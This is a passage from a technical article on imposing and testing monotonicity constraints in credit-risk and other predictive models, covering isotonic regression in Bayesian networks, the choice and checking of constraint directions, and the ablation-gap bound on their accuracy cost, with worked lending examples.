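| Low | Good | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| High | Poor | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| High | Good | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

### Ordering a table

With three possible outcomes, it isn't obvious what counts as a better prediction. The usual answer is stochastic dominance, which compares cumulative probabilities. If *F*(*y*) is the probability of outcome *y* or anything worse, a parent has a positive influence on the outcome when

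*F*(*y* | better value, other parents) ≤ *F*(*y* | worse value, other parents)

for every outcome *y* and every combination of the other parents. Michael Wellman introduced such "qualitative influences" in 1990.

In the lending table, neither the default column nor the last column may rise when income or payment record improves. Four pairs of rows differ in a single input, which gives eight inequalities, and the table satisfies them all. The probability of late repayment can rise or fall, because an improvement may turn some defaults into late repayments. Stochastic dominance also ensures that a lender who prefers on-time repayment to late repayment, and late repayment to default, expects at least as much value from the better-placed applicant, whatever values it assigns to the outcomes within that ranking.

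### Penalizing broken inequalities

The simplest way to fill in a table is to count past cases, but rows with few cases can easily end up in the wrong order by chance. Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich (2005), in *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints*, instead look for the probabilities that make the data most likely, minus a penalty for every broken inequality:

max(0, *F*(*y* | better) − *F*(*y* | worse) + *ε*)².

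Their program starts from the counts and keeps them if they satisfy the constraints. Otherwise it searches for the best compromise between fitting the data and reducing the penalty for broken inequalities. If any inequality is still broken, it increases the penalty's weight and searches again. The program can check every inequality because the table has a finite number of them.

If the data contradict a constraint and the margin *ε* is zero, the best-fitting table gives the two rows the same cumulative probability, so the merit makes no difference there. A positive margin forces a gap between the rows, even though the data don't support one. The margin can't be large, because the gaps add up and their total can't exceed 1. With two parents of three values each, four steps lead from the worst row to the best, so *ε* can be at most 0.25.

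The search sometimes failed to converge, and Altendorf and colleagues had to restart it with a slightly different weight. They also dropped five of their ten data sets because some variables had 8 to 11 parents. If each parent has three values, the conditional probability table for such a variable has between 6,561 and 177,147 rows.

### Pooling by hand

*A new Parameter Learning Method for Bayesian Networks with Qualitative Influences* (Feelders, 2007) replaces the search with isotonic regression, which minimizes the total squared change to the table's estimates, with each row weighted by its number of cases. Al Sadawi and Feelders later used isotonic regression to correct the leaves of oblique trees.

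Suppose a lender refused 10 of 100 applicants with no missed payments, 15 of 50 with one, and 10 of 50 with two or more. The refusal rates are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.20, but they should never fall as missed payments increase. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm merges the two groups that are out of order and gives both their weighted average:

(50 × 0.30 + 50 × 0.20) / 100 = 0.25.

The rates become 0.10, 0.25 and 0.25. The weighted squared change is 50 × 0.05² + 50 × 0.05² = 0.25, while lowering only the middle rate, to 0.20, would give 0.50. If a merged group is out of order with its neighbor, the algorithm merges them too. Had the first rate been 0.28, all three groups would have been merged at 0.265. The running time is proportional to the number of groups.

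When there are more than two outcomes, Feelders adjusts each cumulative share separately, first the share of borrowers who defaulted and then the share who defaulted or paid late. The first adjusted share can't exceed the second, because both come from the same rule for comparing averages over blocks of rows, and in every block the share who defaulted or paid late is at least as large as the share who defaulted.

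For a yes-or-no outcome, pooling gives the table that maximizes the likelihood under the constraints. With more than two outcomes, pooling and constrained maximum likelihood can give different tables, but they performed almost identically in Feelders's tests on real data. Both outperformed plain counting in small simulated samples.

### Several inputs

With several inputs, the algorithm pools along one input at a time and repeats. In this invented example, repayment rates should rise with income and with a better payment record, and all groups are the same size.

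| Stage | Low income, poor record | Low income, good record | High income, poor record | High income, good record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.700 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| Pooled by record | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| Then pooled by income | 0.575 | 0.650 | 0.575 | 0.900 |
| After the second round | 0.594 | 0.613 | 0.594 | 0.900 |
| After the third round | 0.598 | 0.603 | 0.598 | 0.900 |
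| Limit | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.900 |

The rates are already in order after the first round, but the adjustment is not the smallest possible. So before pooling by record again, the algorithm undoes the changes from its last pooling by record and keeps those from pooling by income. It then does the reverse before pooling by income again. Dykstra and Robertson proved in 1982 that this procedure converges to the isotonic regression.

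A round takes time proportional to *kN* for *k* inputs and *N* rows. The best exact method Feelders cites for arbitrary orders takes time proportional to *N*⁴. With 1,000 rows and three inputs, a round takes roughly 3,000 steps and the exact method takes roughly a trillion in total, though the number of rounds varies. *Bivariate Isotonic Regression by Dynamic Programming* (2026) proposes a faster method for grids of two inputs.

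The maximum likelihood estimates used for comparison took more computation. Feelders computed them as mixtures of monotone tables in which every row predicts one outcome with certainty. If the outcome and every parent have three values, there are 10 such tables for one parent, 175 for two and 211,250 for three.

### Ordered tables can give a disordered prediction

Putting every table in order doesn't guarantee a monotone classifier. Suppose income affects repayment directly and also through the size of the loan, which the classifier doesn't observe:

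| | Small loan | Large loan | Share with large loans | Overall repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 80% | 50% | 10% | 77% |
| High income | 90% | 60% | 90% | 63% |

At either loan size, people with higher incomes repay more often, as the lender expects. But the predicted chance of repayment falls from 77% to 63% as income rises, because people with higher incomes take larger loans, which are harder to repay.

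The direction of the arrows matters too. A naive Bayes classifier, one of the simplest Bayesian networks, has arrows from the outcome to each input. Suppose half of all borrowers repay, and incomes are distributed as follows:

| | Low income | Middle income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who repaid | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Borrowers who defaulted | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Predicted chance of repayment | 17% | 83% | 50% |

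The incomes of borrowers who repaid stochastically dominate those of borrowers who defaulted, so the table satisfies the constraint, but the prediction still drops from 83% to 50% between middle and high income. Preventing this drop requires that the ratio of the first row to the second never fall as income rises, which is stricter than stochastic dominance. Altendorf and colleagues' breast-cancer network has arrows from the diagnosis to the cell measurements, so its constraints don't guarantee a monotone diagnosis when each measurement has three or more bands.

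### Verifying a whole network

Van der Gaag, Bodlaender and Feelders (2004), in *Monotonicity in Bayesian Networks*, define monotonicity for the final prediction in two ways. A network is monotone in distribution if better inputs always give a stochastically dominant distribution of outcomes. It is monotone in mode if better inputs never lower the most likely outcome. Their example shows that the first doesn't imply the second. In lending terms, it looks like this:

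| | Default | Late repayment | Repayment on time | Most likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse-placed applicant | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.40 | On time |
| Better-placed applicant | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Late |

The better-placed applicant has the dominant distribution, but a lender that approves only people whose most likely outcome is repayment on time would refuse that applicant and approve the other. A cut-off on the probability of repayment on time avoids this. Using the median outcome, as in a method that Duivesteijn and Feelders describe, also avoids it. With only two outcomes, monotonicity in distribution does imply monotonicity in mode.

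Verifying either property is extremely hard in general (coNP^PP-complete). Computing even one prediction can be hard in a large network, and verification has to rule out violations among all comparable pairs. The proof takes an arbitrary network and adds an input that switches the output to "no" when raised. While this input is low, the output can be "yes" only if some combination of the original inputs makes a chosen event sufficiently likely. Finding a violation therefore means finding such a combination, which is already known to be hard. Verification is still hard (coNP-complete) for polytrees, networks with at most one path between any two variables.

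Van der Gaag and colleagues therefore propose an approximate check that uses only signs. Each arrow gets a plus for a positive influence, a minus for a negative one, a zero for none, and a question mark if the direction varies. Signs multiply along a path, and parallel paths with opposite signs combine into a question mark. In the loan size example, income has a positive direct path to repayment and a negative path through loan size, so the combined sign is a question mark.

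The check is fast and a plus or minus is always correct, but a question mark may mean only that the check is too crude. Bounding the probabilities of unobserved variables can sometimes show whether the network is monotone. In one example, the effect of an input depended on a hidden variable whose probability had to lie between 0.3 and 0.5. Within those bounds, the output's probability was 0.67 to 0.69 for the higher input value and 0.47 to 0.57 for the lower one, so the network was monotone. Computing such bounds can take exponential time, but they tighten the longer the program runs.

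Van der Gaag and colleagues tried the check on a network for determining the stage of esophageal cancer. Of its 23 test results, 21 had a natural order, and the check confirmed monotonicity for 19 of those 21. The other two were real violations, which explained why the network got the stage wrong for one group of patients.

### Newer probabilistic models

Probabilistic circuits represent the joint distribution of many variables through nested sums and products, which lets them compute many conditional probabilities exactly and quickly. In *A Unified Framework for Human-Allied Learning of Probabilistic Circuits*, Karanam, Mathur and colleagues (2024) train these circuits with squared penalties much like those of Altendorf and colleagues. The constraint is soft because the program stops after a set number of attempts and may check only some of the pairs.

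Their monotonicity condition also compares probabilities given one variable alone, such as the risk of gestational diabetes at different ages, without holding the other variables fixed. A circuit could therefore satisfy the condition and still get the direction of that variable's effect wrong for some patients.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach for Explainable Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2026) uses a learned distribution to find which influences are monotone, instead of imposing monotonicity on the distribution. Its test allows a small tolerance, so it can accept influences that slightly violate monotonicity.

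*Learning Monotonic Probabilities with a Generative Cost Model* (Tang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that is monotone by construction. The model gives each applicant a random hidden threshold for every constrained input and predicts the probability that the applicant clears them all. Raising a constrained input can never lower this probability, because the distribution of the thresholds may depend on the unconstrained inputs but not on the constrained ones.

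Tang and colleagues state that every continuous monotone probability has this form. That is true for one merit but not for several, because the form limits how far one merit can substitute for another. Suppose 80% of people with only a high income repay, 80% of those with only a good record, and 90% of those with both. In the model, anyone who clears the thresholds with one merit also clears them with both, so at most 90% can clear them with income alone or record alone. At least 80 + 80 − 90 = 70% must then clear them in both cases. These people don't need either merit, so the model has to predict at least 70% for applicants with neither, even if the true figure is 10%.

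On loan-default data the model was 65.3% accurate, the same as smooth min-max networks. Tang and colleagues also offer a looser version in which a hidden factor drives both the merits and the outcome. It did slightly better on some data sets but doesn't guarantee monotonicity.

### Comparing applicants directly

Nonparametric classifiers rely on past cases without assuming a particular formula. Duivesteijn and Feelders first relabel past cases to remove violations of monotonicity, then find which decisions on a new loan applicant would not create another violation. The lender must approve anyone at least as good as an approved case and refuse anyone no better than a refused one. If neither rule applies, the lender uses the majority decision among the most similar past cases.

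Decisions for two new applicants can still violate the monotonicity constraint. To prevent this, the program has to store each new decision and make later ones consistent with it, so the result for one applicant may depend on who applied earlier. This procedure hardly affected error rates in tests, but a lender might find it difficult to justify that dependence to someone it refused.

Ben-David's older Ordinal Learning Model gives a new applicant the highest class found among stored cases that rank no higher than the applicant on any attribute. This rule is monotone and doesn't depend on who else applies, but it ignores similar cases that rank higher on some attributes and lower on others. If no stored case qualifies, the model assigns the class of the nearest case, which can violate monotonicity.

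Isotonic regression can also serve as a classifier. For yes-or-no outcomes, it can find the monotone labeling with the fewest errors on the training data. *Monotone Classification with Relative Approximations* (2025) studies how many labels an algorithm must look up to get close to that minimum, which matters when labels are expensive.

*Isotonic Distributional Regression* (Henzi and colleagues, 2019) estimates the whole distribution of an outcome, such as the amount repaid, under a stochastic dominance constraint, and shows that the solution is unique. *Survival Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2026) extends this to estimating the time until an event from data in which some cases are incomplete, such as loans that have not defaulted but still might.

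All these methods work less well with many inputs, because few people are then comparable. *Influence as soft sparsity* (2026), which gives credit scoring as one motivation, shows that estimation is easier if the inputs' total influence on the outcome is small, even if the developer doesn't know beforehand which inputs matter.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process treats the unknown score as a random curve and uses the data to infer which curves are plausible, so its predictions include a measure of uncertainty. The slopes of these curves also follow a Gaussian distribution. Riihimäki and Vehtari (2010), in *Gaussian processes with monotonicity information*, use this to add virtual observations that the slope is positive at chosen points, which makes curves that clearly fall at those points very unlikely. Their method works for both classification and numerical outcomes.

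The constraint applies only at the chosen points. Zhang, Everink and Jørgensen (2025), in *Fast Gaussian Processes under Monotonicity Constraints*, explain that with enough well-spread points, smooth curves are likely, but not guaranteed, to be approximately monotone elsewhere. According to *Featuremetric benchmarking* (2025), adding *M* points to *N* observations increases the computation in Riihimäki and Vehtari's method from the order of *N*³ to (*N* + *M*)³, so doubling *N* + *M* requires about eight times as much computation. The number of points needed also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Zhang and colleagues speed up the calculation by solving many randomized optimization problems, but still check only a finite set of points.

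Jensen (2026), in *Positive, monotone, and convex Gaussian process regression with Laplacian eigenfunctions*, constrains a whole interval at once. The method writes each curve as *g*(*x*) + *γh*(*x*), where *h* rises throughout the interval and *g* can go up and down. The curve never falls if and only if

*γ* ≥ max over *x* of −*g*′(*x*) / *h*′(*x*).

If *h* rises by 1 per unit everywhere and the steepest fall in *g* is 3 per unit, *γ* must be at least 3. This inequality covers every point in the interval. However, the method handles only one input and assumes a numerical outcome with Gaussian noise, so a lender predicting default from several inputs would need a different method.

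## How are the constraints chosen, and what if one is wrong?

A developer has to decide which inputs to constrain, and in which direction, before training starts. The software enforces a mistaken choice as strictly as a sound one. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Petr Koklev describes a procedure for models that predict loan default or bankruptcy. Koklev first looks for a direction that both economic reasoning and earlier research on credit risk support, then compares it with the training data, and finally checks that the numbers that code each input run in the intended order. The comparison excludes the test data so that they still give a fair measure of accuracy. If the evidence is mixed, the input stays unconstrained.

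The number of constraints this produces varies widely. For loans from Lending Club, Koklev constrained three of eight inputs (income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio). For Polish companies at risk of bankruptcy, the number was 41 of 64, because most of the inputs were financial ratios with a textbook interpretation, such as profit divided by assets.

### Checking the codes

The coding check is easy to get wrong. Chen and Ye describe marital status in the Taiwanese credit-card data as coded 1 for married, 2 for single, 3 for divorced and 0 for others. Koklev, who reports keeping the original codes, required predicted risk to rise with this number because single people and "others" default more often than married people. But "others" have the lowest code, so the constraint prevents the model from rating them as riskier than married people, which contradicts the stated reason. The late-payment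 codes have a similar problem at the lower end, where −2 means the customer didn't use the card, −1 that they paid in full and 0 that they carried a balance. Chen and Ye say they are unsure how to order these three.

A ratio can change meaning when its denominator becomes negative. One of Koklev's constraints on the Polish data requires that predicted risk never fall as long-term debt divided by equity rises. A company with debt of 50 and equity of 100 has a ratio of 0.5. If losses push its equity down to −10, the ratio becomes −5, and the constraint requires the model to rate the now insolvent company no riskier than before, all else equal.

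### Beliefs and norms

Some constraints encode a belief about the world, for example that people with higher incomes default less often, all else equal. Others encode a norm, for example that a lender should not penalize anyone for a higher income. The software receives the same inequality in both cases, but good evidence that the relation runs the other way is a reason to drop a constraint based on a belief, but not one based on a norm, such as the duties Wang and Gupta describe.

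Chen and Zhang defend one constraint on both predictive and moral grounds. They want recent missed payments to count at least as much as old ones, partly because recent information usually predicts better. But they would enforce the rule even if old missed payments turned out to predict better, because forgiveness matters morally and people need a chance to improve. They point out that credit records already work somewhat like this, since a missed payment can disappear from them after about seven years.

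A developer who imposes a norm should expect to lose some accuracy. *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* (2021) calls a set of permitted classifiers misspecified if even the best of them makes more errors than the best classifier overall, and notes that this is likely when the constraints are unrelated to assumptions about the data. It helps to record whether each constraint is a norm or a belief about the data. Otherwise a later developer may remove a norm because it lowers accuracy, or keep a false belief because they mistake it for a norm.

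### Comparing two inputs

The rule about recent and old missed payments needs a different kind of constraint. Suppose a model adds 10 points of risk for each recent missed payment and 20 for each old one. The model is monotone in both inputs, because another missed payment of either kind raises the risk, but it gives someone who missed one payment five years ago a higher risk than someone who missed one last month.

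Chen and Ye call the missing condition pairwise monotonicity. If *r* and *o* are the numbers of recent and old missed payments, *x* is everything else and *f* is the predicted risk, it requires

*f*(*r* + *c*, *o*, *x*) ≥ *f*(*r*, *o* + *c*, *x*) whenever *r* = *o* and *c* > 0.

When the numbers of recent and old missed payments are equal (*r* = *o*), extra recent ones must raise the risk at least as much as the same number of extra old ones. The rule is limited to this condition so that it doesn't apply to doubtful cases. Chen and Ye give the example of credit applications, which also suggest risk. One recent application should count at least as much as one old one, but it isn't clear whether five recent applications are worse than two recent and three old ones. The fifth recent application may add little, and a pattern that continues over years may itself be a bad sign.

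For differences in severity, Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, drop the condition *r* = *o*. Under the resulting "strong" version, replacing a less serious event with a more serious one must never lower the risk, whatever else is on the record. They show why this matters with a neural network that has one curve per input and satisfies both ordinary monotonicity and the weaker pairwise rule. The table shows how much the network adds to the log-odds of default.

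| Length of delay | No late payments | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–59 days | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 60–89 days | 0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 90 days or more | 0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Suppose a customer with one late payment in each of the two longer categories falls behind again. If they pay after 30 to 59 days, their total is 0.8 + 1.4 + 1.7 = 3.9. If they pay after 60 to 89 days, they have two payments in that category and their total is 1.7 + 1.7 = 3.4, so they get the better score by paying later. Chen and Ye add that this flaw may never show up in the data, because customers who understand the rule will avoid the combination it penalizes.

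A model with separate curves can't easily satisfy the strong rule. If the curve for the more serious event is flat anywhere, the curve for the less serious event can't rise anywhere, so the model has to ignore the less serious event. Chen and Ye therefore let the three inputs interact. Their revised network gives 3.1 to the customer who pays sooner and 3.2 to the one who waits, and it predicts about as well as the original.

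A lender can also get the strong rule from ordinary software by changing the inputs. The lender counts the payments at least 30 days late, at least 60 days late and at least 90 days late, instead of the payments in each band, and constrains all three counts. A payment that moves from the first band to the second then raises the second count and leaves the others unchanged, so the predicted risk can't fall.

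### When the direction varies

Some inputs have no single direction. Koklev leaves age unconstrained because its relation to default is often U-shaped, with the youngest and oldest borrowers at higher risk. A constraint in either direction would force the model to flatten one arm of the U. If a developer is confident about where the curve turns, say at 45, they can replace age with two inputs, the smaller of age and 45 and the larger of age and 45, and constrain predicted risk to fall with the first and rise with the second.

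The direction can also depend on another input. A long time in the same job is usually a good sign, but for someone on a fixed-term contract it may mean the job is about to end. The developer can use separate inputs for years in a permanent job and years in a temporary one, and constrain only the first.

Constraints are harder to choose for inputs that stand in for information the model lacks. Suppose a model's inputs are the size of a loan, its length and the share of income that goes to monthly payments, but not income itself. Ignoring interest, a loan of $12,000 costs $500 a month over two years and $250 a month over four. If the payments take up 10% of income in both cases, the first borrower earns $5,000 a month and the second $2,500. With the other two inputs held fixed, a longer loan therefore means a borrower with a lower income. A constraint that treats longer loans as riskier may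 be right for this model even if extra time makes any given loan easier to repay, and the correct direction could reverse once the lender adds income. Constraints need to be checked again when the set of inputs changes.

The lender's own actions can also be missing from the data. In the Taiwanese data, the share of customers who default rises with payment delays of up to three months, then falls at four. Chen and Ye suggest that lenders pass old debts to collection agencies, which press hard for payment, and that people with bad records often can't get a card and so never enter the data. If collectors are the reason, customers four months behind really do default less often, but only because the collectors pressed them to pay. The constraint would then make predictions worse for a lender that keeps using the same collectors and better for one that stops.

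### Reversing the directions on purpose

Koklev measured the effect of wrong-sign constraints by training XGBoost models with every constraint reversed, so that, for example, a higher income could only raise the predicted risk. The table shows how much AUC fell relative to a model with no constraints.

| Data set | Constrained inputs | Loss with the chosen directions | Loss with all directions reversed |
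|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Lending Club | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 9 of 23 | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Polish companies | 41 of 64 | 2.3% | about 3.7% |
| German credit | 4 of 20 | 1.1% | 2.5% |

The loss averaged 8.6% with reversed directions and 0.9% with the chosen ones. For the small German data set, neither loss was clearly different from zero.

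A model can usually limit the harm from a reversed constraint by ignoring the input, so these losses depend largely on how much the constrained inputs matter to the prediction. They were large for Give Me Some Credit, where the constrained inputs include three measures of late payment. The small difference for the Polish companies is harder to interpret. Koklev suggests that constraining these data in either direction lowers accuracy. Some of the 41 directions may also be wrong.

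Koklev takes the overall gap as support for the chosen directions. It supports them as a group, but reversing them all at once can't show that each one is right. For the Taiwanese data, Koklev assumed that a higher credit limit means a higher risk of default because the customer can owe more. Lenders usually give high limits to customers they trust, so the opposite seems at least as likely. Six of the nine constraints concern late payments, and their effect could easily hide a mistake about the limit. Reversing one constraint at a time would be more informative, though even then correlated inputs could make up for a wrong constraint.

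### When wrong constraints help

Feelders ran a similar test in 2007 and got an apparently opposite result. He simulated part of a Bayesian network in which two inputs with three values each influenced an outcome with three values, giving a table of nine rows. He drew between 5 and 100 cases per row, estimated the probabilities by plain counting and with constraints, and measured how far the estimates were from the true probabilities. In one version, both inputs lowered the outcome, but the constraints required them to raise it. The constrained estimates were still closer to the truth than the unconstrained ones. With few cases per row, they even seemed closer than estimates made with correct constraints.

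Isotonic regression can reduce error even when the constraint is wrong, because it averages groups together and averages are less noisy than small counts. Suppose the true repayment rates are 50% for people with a poor record and 60% for people with a good one. A lender has five past cases from each group, and two people with poor records and four with good ones repaid, so the observed rates are 40% and 80%. A wrong-sign constraint requires that the second rate not exceed the first, so the program gives both groups the average, 60%. The observed rates are off by 10 and 20 points, while the wrongly constrained estimates are off by 10 and 0.

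Feelders then smoothed all the estimates by adding one imaginary case to every outcome in every row, which reduces noise without assuming the direction of any influence. This removed most of the advantage of the wrong constraints. Some remained at 5 and 10 cases per row, but by 20 the unconstrained estimates were better than the constrained maximum likelihood ones. With correct constraints, the constrained estimates were still slightly better at 100 cases per row. When Feelders made the true influences stronger, wrong constraints gave worse estimates than no constraints even in the smallest samples.

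Something similar may have happened with real medical data on Pima women. Altendorf and colleagues describe monotonicity statements as natural and easy for experts to supply. They had specified that body-mass index rises with age, number of pregnancies and family risk of diabetes. Feelders found that the full data set violates the pregnancy rule. Yet estimates that obeyed all three rules had a slightly lower average prediction error on new cases than unconstrained ones, though the difference was not statistically clear.

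Good accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a constraint is true. A false constraint may not reduce accuracy because the input hardly matters, because other inputs carry the same information, or because the averaging reduces noise. A developer can rule out the last explanation by comparing the constrained model with an unconstrained one that has been smoothed just as carefully. A large, repeatable loss of accuracy is more informative because it suggests that a constraint conflicts with the pattern in the data. If the developer imposed the constraint because they believed it was true, they should look for the reason for the conflict and may have to drop the constraint.

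### Testing for monotonicity

Statistical tests check more directly whether a relation is monotone. They are needed because averages can be out of order by chance even when the true relation is monotone. Chen and Zhang simulated data sets of 10,000 cases from a curve that always rises but gradually flattens, with few cases at high input values. In one typical setting, only about 16 of the 10,000 cases had an input value of 4. The averages were out of order in 0.7% to 30% of the data sets, depending on the noise, the shape of the curve and the spread of the cases. In a simulation with two inputs, the pairwise rule appeared to fail 69% of the time although it was true.

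The usual test assumes that the relation is monotone and rejects that assumption only if the data provide strong evidence against it. *Decomposition with Monotone B-splines* (2024) describes several versions. One from 1998 smooths the data until the fitted curve is monotone, and rejects monotonicity if this takes far more smoothing than chance would explain. Hall and Heckman showed in 2000 that this works poorly where the true curve is flat or nearly flat, and they proposed looking at local slopes instead. Flat stretches are common in credit data, where a fifth missed payment, for example, may add little to the risk.

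*Multiple testing of a function's monotonicity* (2026) tests monotonicity separately for each step along the curve, for example from each tenth of the income range to the next. This can help a developer who wants to constrain only part of an input's range. Ten independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time, so the method limits the chance of even one false alarm across all the tests.

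Failing to reject monotonicity in one of these tests doesn't prove it, especially with few cases. A test of only one input doesn't hold the others fixed, so it can reject a constraint that is true when they are fixed. *Testing Regression Monotonicity in Econometric Models* (2012) presents its test as the first to allow for several inputs. Koklev relied on plots of how predictions change with each input rather than formal tests, but suggests that tests on the training data could make the choice of constraints less subjective.

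## How much accuracy can a constraint cost in principle?

The best possible model under a monotonicity constraint is at least as accurate as the best possible model that leaves out the constrained inputs. If the most accurate model is already monotone, the constraint does not reduce accuracy at all. But developers rarely find the best possible model, because their data are limited and their training methods imperfect, so the loss of accuracy they measure can be larger or smaller than the loss between the best possible models.

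Suppose the best model of a certain kind would reach an AUC of 0.80, and the best one that obeys the monotonicity constraints would reach 0.79. In principle, the constraints lower AUC by 0.01. Now suppose a lender with limited data trains one model of each sort. The unconstrained model falls 0.04 short of its best and reaches 0.76, while the constrained one falls 0.02 short and reaches 0.77, so the lender measures a gain of 0.01 from the constraints.

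### Less room for noise

A constrained model can overfit less because it has fewer ways to fit noise. *DISSOLVR* (2026), a paper on predicting how well chemicals dissolve, uses a standard measure of this, which is how closely the best-fitting model can match training labels assigned by coin toss. Monotone models can't match these labels better than the full class of models does, because they are part of that class. How much worse they match depends on the data. Ten people with different incomes can be split into approved and refused in 1,024 ways, but only 11 of these are monotone in income. If no two people in the data are comparable, the constraint rules out no splits.

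There is a stronger result for cases where the true relation really is monotone. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2008), in *Improving Point and Interval Estimates of Monotone Functions by Rearrangement*, take any estimated curve and sort its values into increasing order. They prove that the sorted curve is never further from the truth than the original, whatever the sample size and however the statistician got the estimate. In this invented example, a lender estimates repayment rates for two groups of the same size:

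| | Poor record | Good record | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 70% | |
| Original estimate | 80% | 60% | 1,000 |
| Sorted | 60% | 80% | 200 |
| Isotonic regression | 70% | 70% | 400 |

With more groups, sorting is a series of such swaps, none of which increases the error. Isotonic regression, which averages the two estimates here, has the same guarantee. Sorting is more accurate than averaging if the true rates are far apart, and less accurate if they are close. If the true rates had been 69% and 71%, the squared error would have been 162 for sorting and 2 for averaging.

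This benefit shrinks as the sample grows. Westling, van der Laan and Carone (2018), in *Correcting an estimator of a multivariate monotone function with isotonic regression*, prove that the correction never increases the largest error. They also show that, under some smoothness conditions, the correction makes practically no difference in large samples if the true function rises everywhere.

These theorems are about correcting a finished estimate, so they don't guarantee that training with a constraint will help, though it sometimes does. Sill and Abu-Mostafa report in *Monotonicity* that encouraging monotonicity significantly improved predictions on a credit-card task and a medical one. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* reports a slight gain on Lending Club data, but that could be due to chance.

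### How much data monotone models need

Monotonicity alone gives little protection against noise when there are many inputs. Learning theorists often describe a class of classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. For monotone classifiers, according to *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing* (2020), this equals the size of the largest group of people in which no two are comparable. A monotone classifier can approve or refuse the members of such a group in any combination, but if two people are comparable, it can't approve only the worse-placed one.

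With a single input, any two people are comparable, so the VC dimension of monotone classifiers is 1. With ten yes-or-no merits it is 252, the number of ways to have exactly five of them, and with twenty it is 184,756. With two continuous inputs, such as income and savings, it is infinite, because there can be a group of any size in which whoever earns more has saved less. The VC dimension measures the worst case, and *Monotonicity and connectedness in learning systems* (Sill, 1998) shows that the typical case is much better. For many distributions of inputs, monotone classifiers can label a random sample in only a modest number of ways, which makes it possible to bound their errors on new cases.

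Han, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Isotonic regression in general dimensions*, calculate how fast the error shrinks for numerical outcomes. With *n* cases and *d* constrained inputs, where *d* is at least two, the average squared error of isotonic regression is at worst roughly proportional to

*n*^(−1/*d*).

Halving this error takes about 2^*d* times as many cases, where *d* is the number of inputs. That is four times as many with two inputs, 32 with five and about a thousand with ten. No other method that assumes only monotonicity can guarantee a much faster rate. *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* derives the same rate for classifiers with three or more inputs, as an upper limit on how many more errors they make than the best monotone classifier.

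Most lenders don't need a thousand times as much data, because their models are restricted in other ways too. Han and colleagues note that if the score is a sum of separate rising curves, one for each input, halving the error takes only about 2.8 times as many cases, however many inputs there are.

Finding the best monotone classifier can also take too much computation. Lange and Vasilyan (2023), in *Agnostic proper learning of monotone functions*, give a method for *n* yes-or-no inputs whose running time grows roughly as

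2^(√*n*/*ε*),

where *ε* is how far the error rate may exceed that of the best monotone rule. This is close to the known lower limit. With 100 inputs and an *ε* of 0.2, the formula gives 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion steps. Practical training programs therefore search among simpler models and often settle for a good one.

### The ablation bound

Kriuk (2026), in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*, proves a limit on the price that needs no assumption about the data. For a constraint on income, the proof goes like this:

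1. A model that ignores income gives the same score at every income. Its score never falls as income rises, so it satisfies the constraint.
2. The models that satisfy the constraint therefore include all those that ignore income.
3. The best model in a larger collection is at least as good as the best in a smaller one. So the best constrained model is at least as good as the best model without income, and at most as good as the best unconstrained one.

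Subtracting each from the accuracy of the best unconstrained model gives

0 ≤ price of monotonicity ≤ ablation gap.

The ablation gap is the accuracy lost by removing the constrained inputs. If the best model has an AUC of 0.78 with income and 0.76 without it, a constraint on income can lower the AUC by at most 0.02.

With several constraints, the developer has to remove all the constrained inputs together to find the limit. Removing income alone might lower accuracy by 0.01, and so might removing savings alone, because each partly makes up for the loss of the other. If removing both lowers accuracy by 0.05, then constraining both can lower it by at most 0.05.

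The proof holds for any measure, including AUC and the Brier score, and for any kind of model that can ignore an input. Boosted trees, for example, can ignore income by never splitting on it. The proof also covers soft constraints if the penalty is zero for models that ignore the input. It covers Chen and Ye's rule about recent and old missed payments too, because a model that ignores both satisfies the rule.

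The same limit applies to wrong-sign constraints, because a model that ignores income satisfies those too. So if two developers disagree about whether a high credit limit is a good or a bad sign, their choice can't change the best model's accuracy by more than leaving out the credit limit would.

An extreme example shows that the accuracy loss can reach its upper limit. Suppose half of a lender's applicants have a good payment record and half have a poor one, and that everyone with a poor record repays while everyone with a good record defaults. An unconstrained model makes no errors. The best a monotone model can do is approve everyone or refuse everyone, which is wrong half the time, because its only other option is to approve only applicants with good records, which is wrong every time. A model that ignores the record is also wrong half the time, so the accuracy loss and the ablation gap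 are both one half.

The ablation gap therefore helps a developer interpret the accuracy lost to a constraint. If the gap is large and the loss is close to it, that is a warning that the constraint makes the input almost useless. A loss close to zero gives the chosen direction some support, but only if the gap is large.

### When other inputs carry the same information

Kriuk tested the bound on records of 26,681 fires in Europe and Asia. Boosted trees classified each fire as a controlled burn, an uncontrolled burn or a wildfire, which Kriuk treats as increasing levels of severity. The constraints applied to temperature, humidity, wind and rain. One version used textbook directions, such as more severe fires in hotter weather. Another took each direction from the average effect in the training data.

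The measure was macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the three classes equal weight, even though 89% of the fires were wildfires. The table shows the results for the constraint directions taken from the data.

| | Location included | Location left out |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained model | 0.8316 | 0.7358 |
| Constrained model | 0.7843 | 0.3888 |
| Model without the weather inputs | 0.7028 | 0.3132 |
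| Price | 0.0473 | 0.3470 |
| Ablation gap | 0.1288 | 0.4226 |

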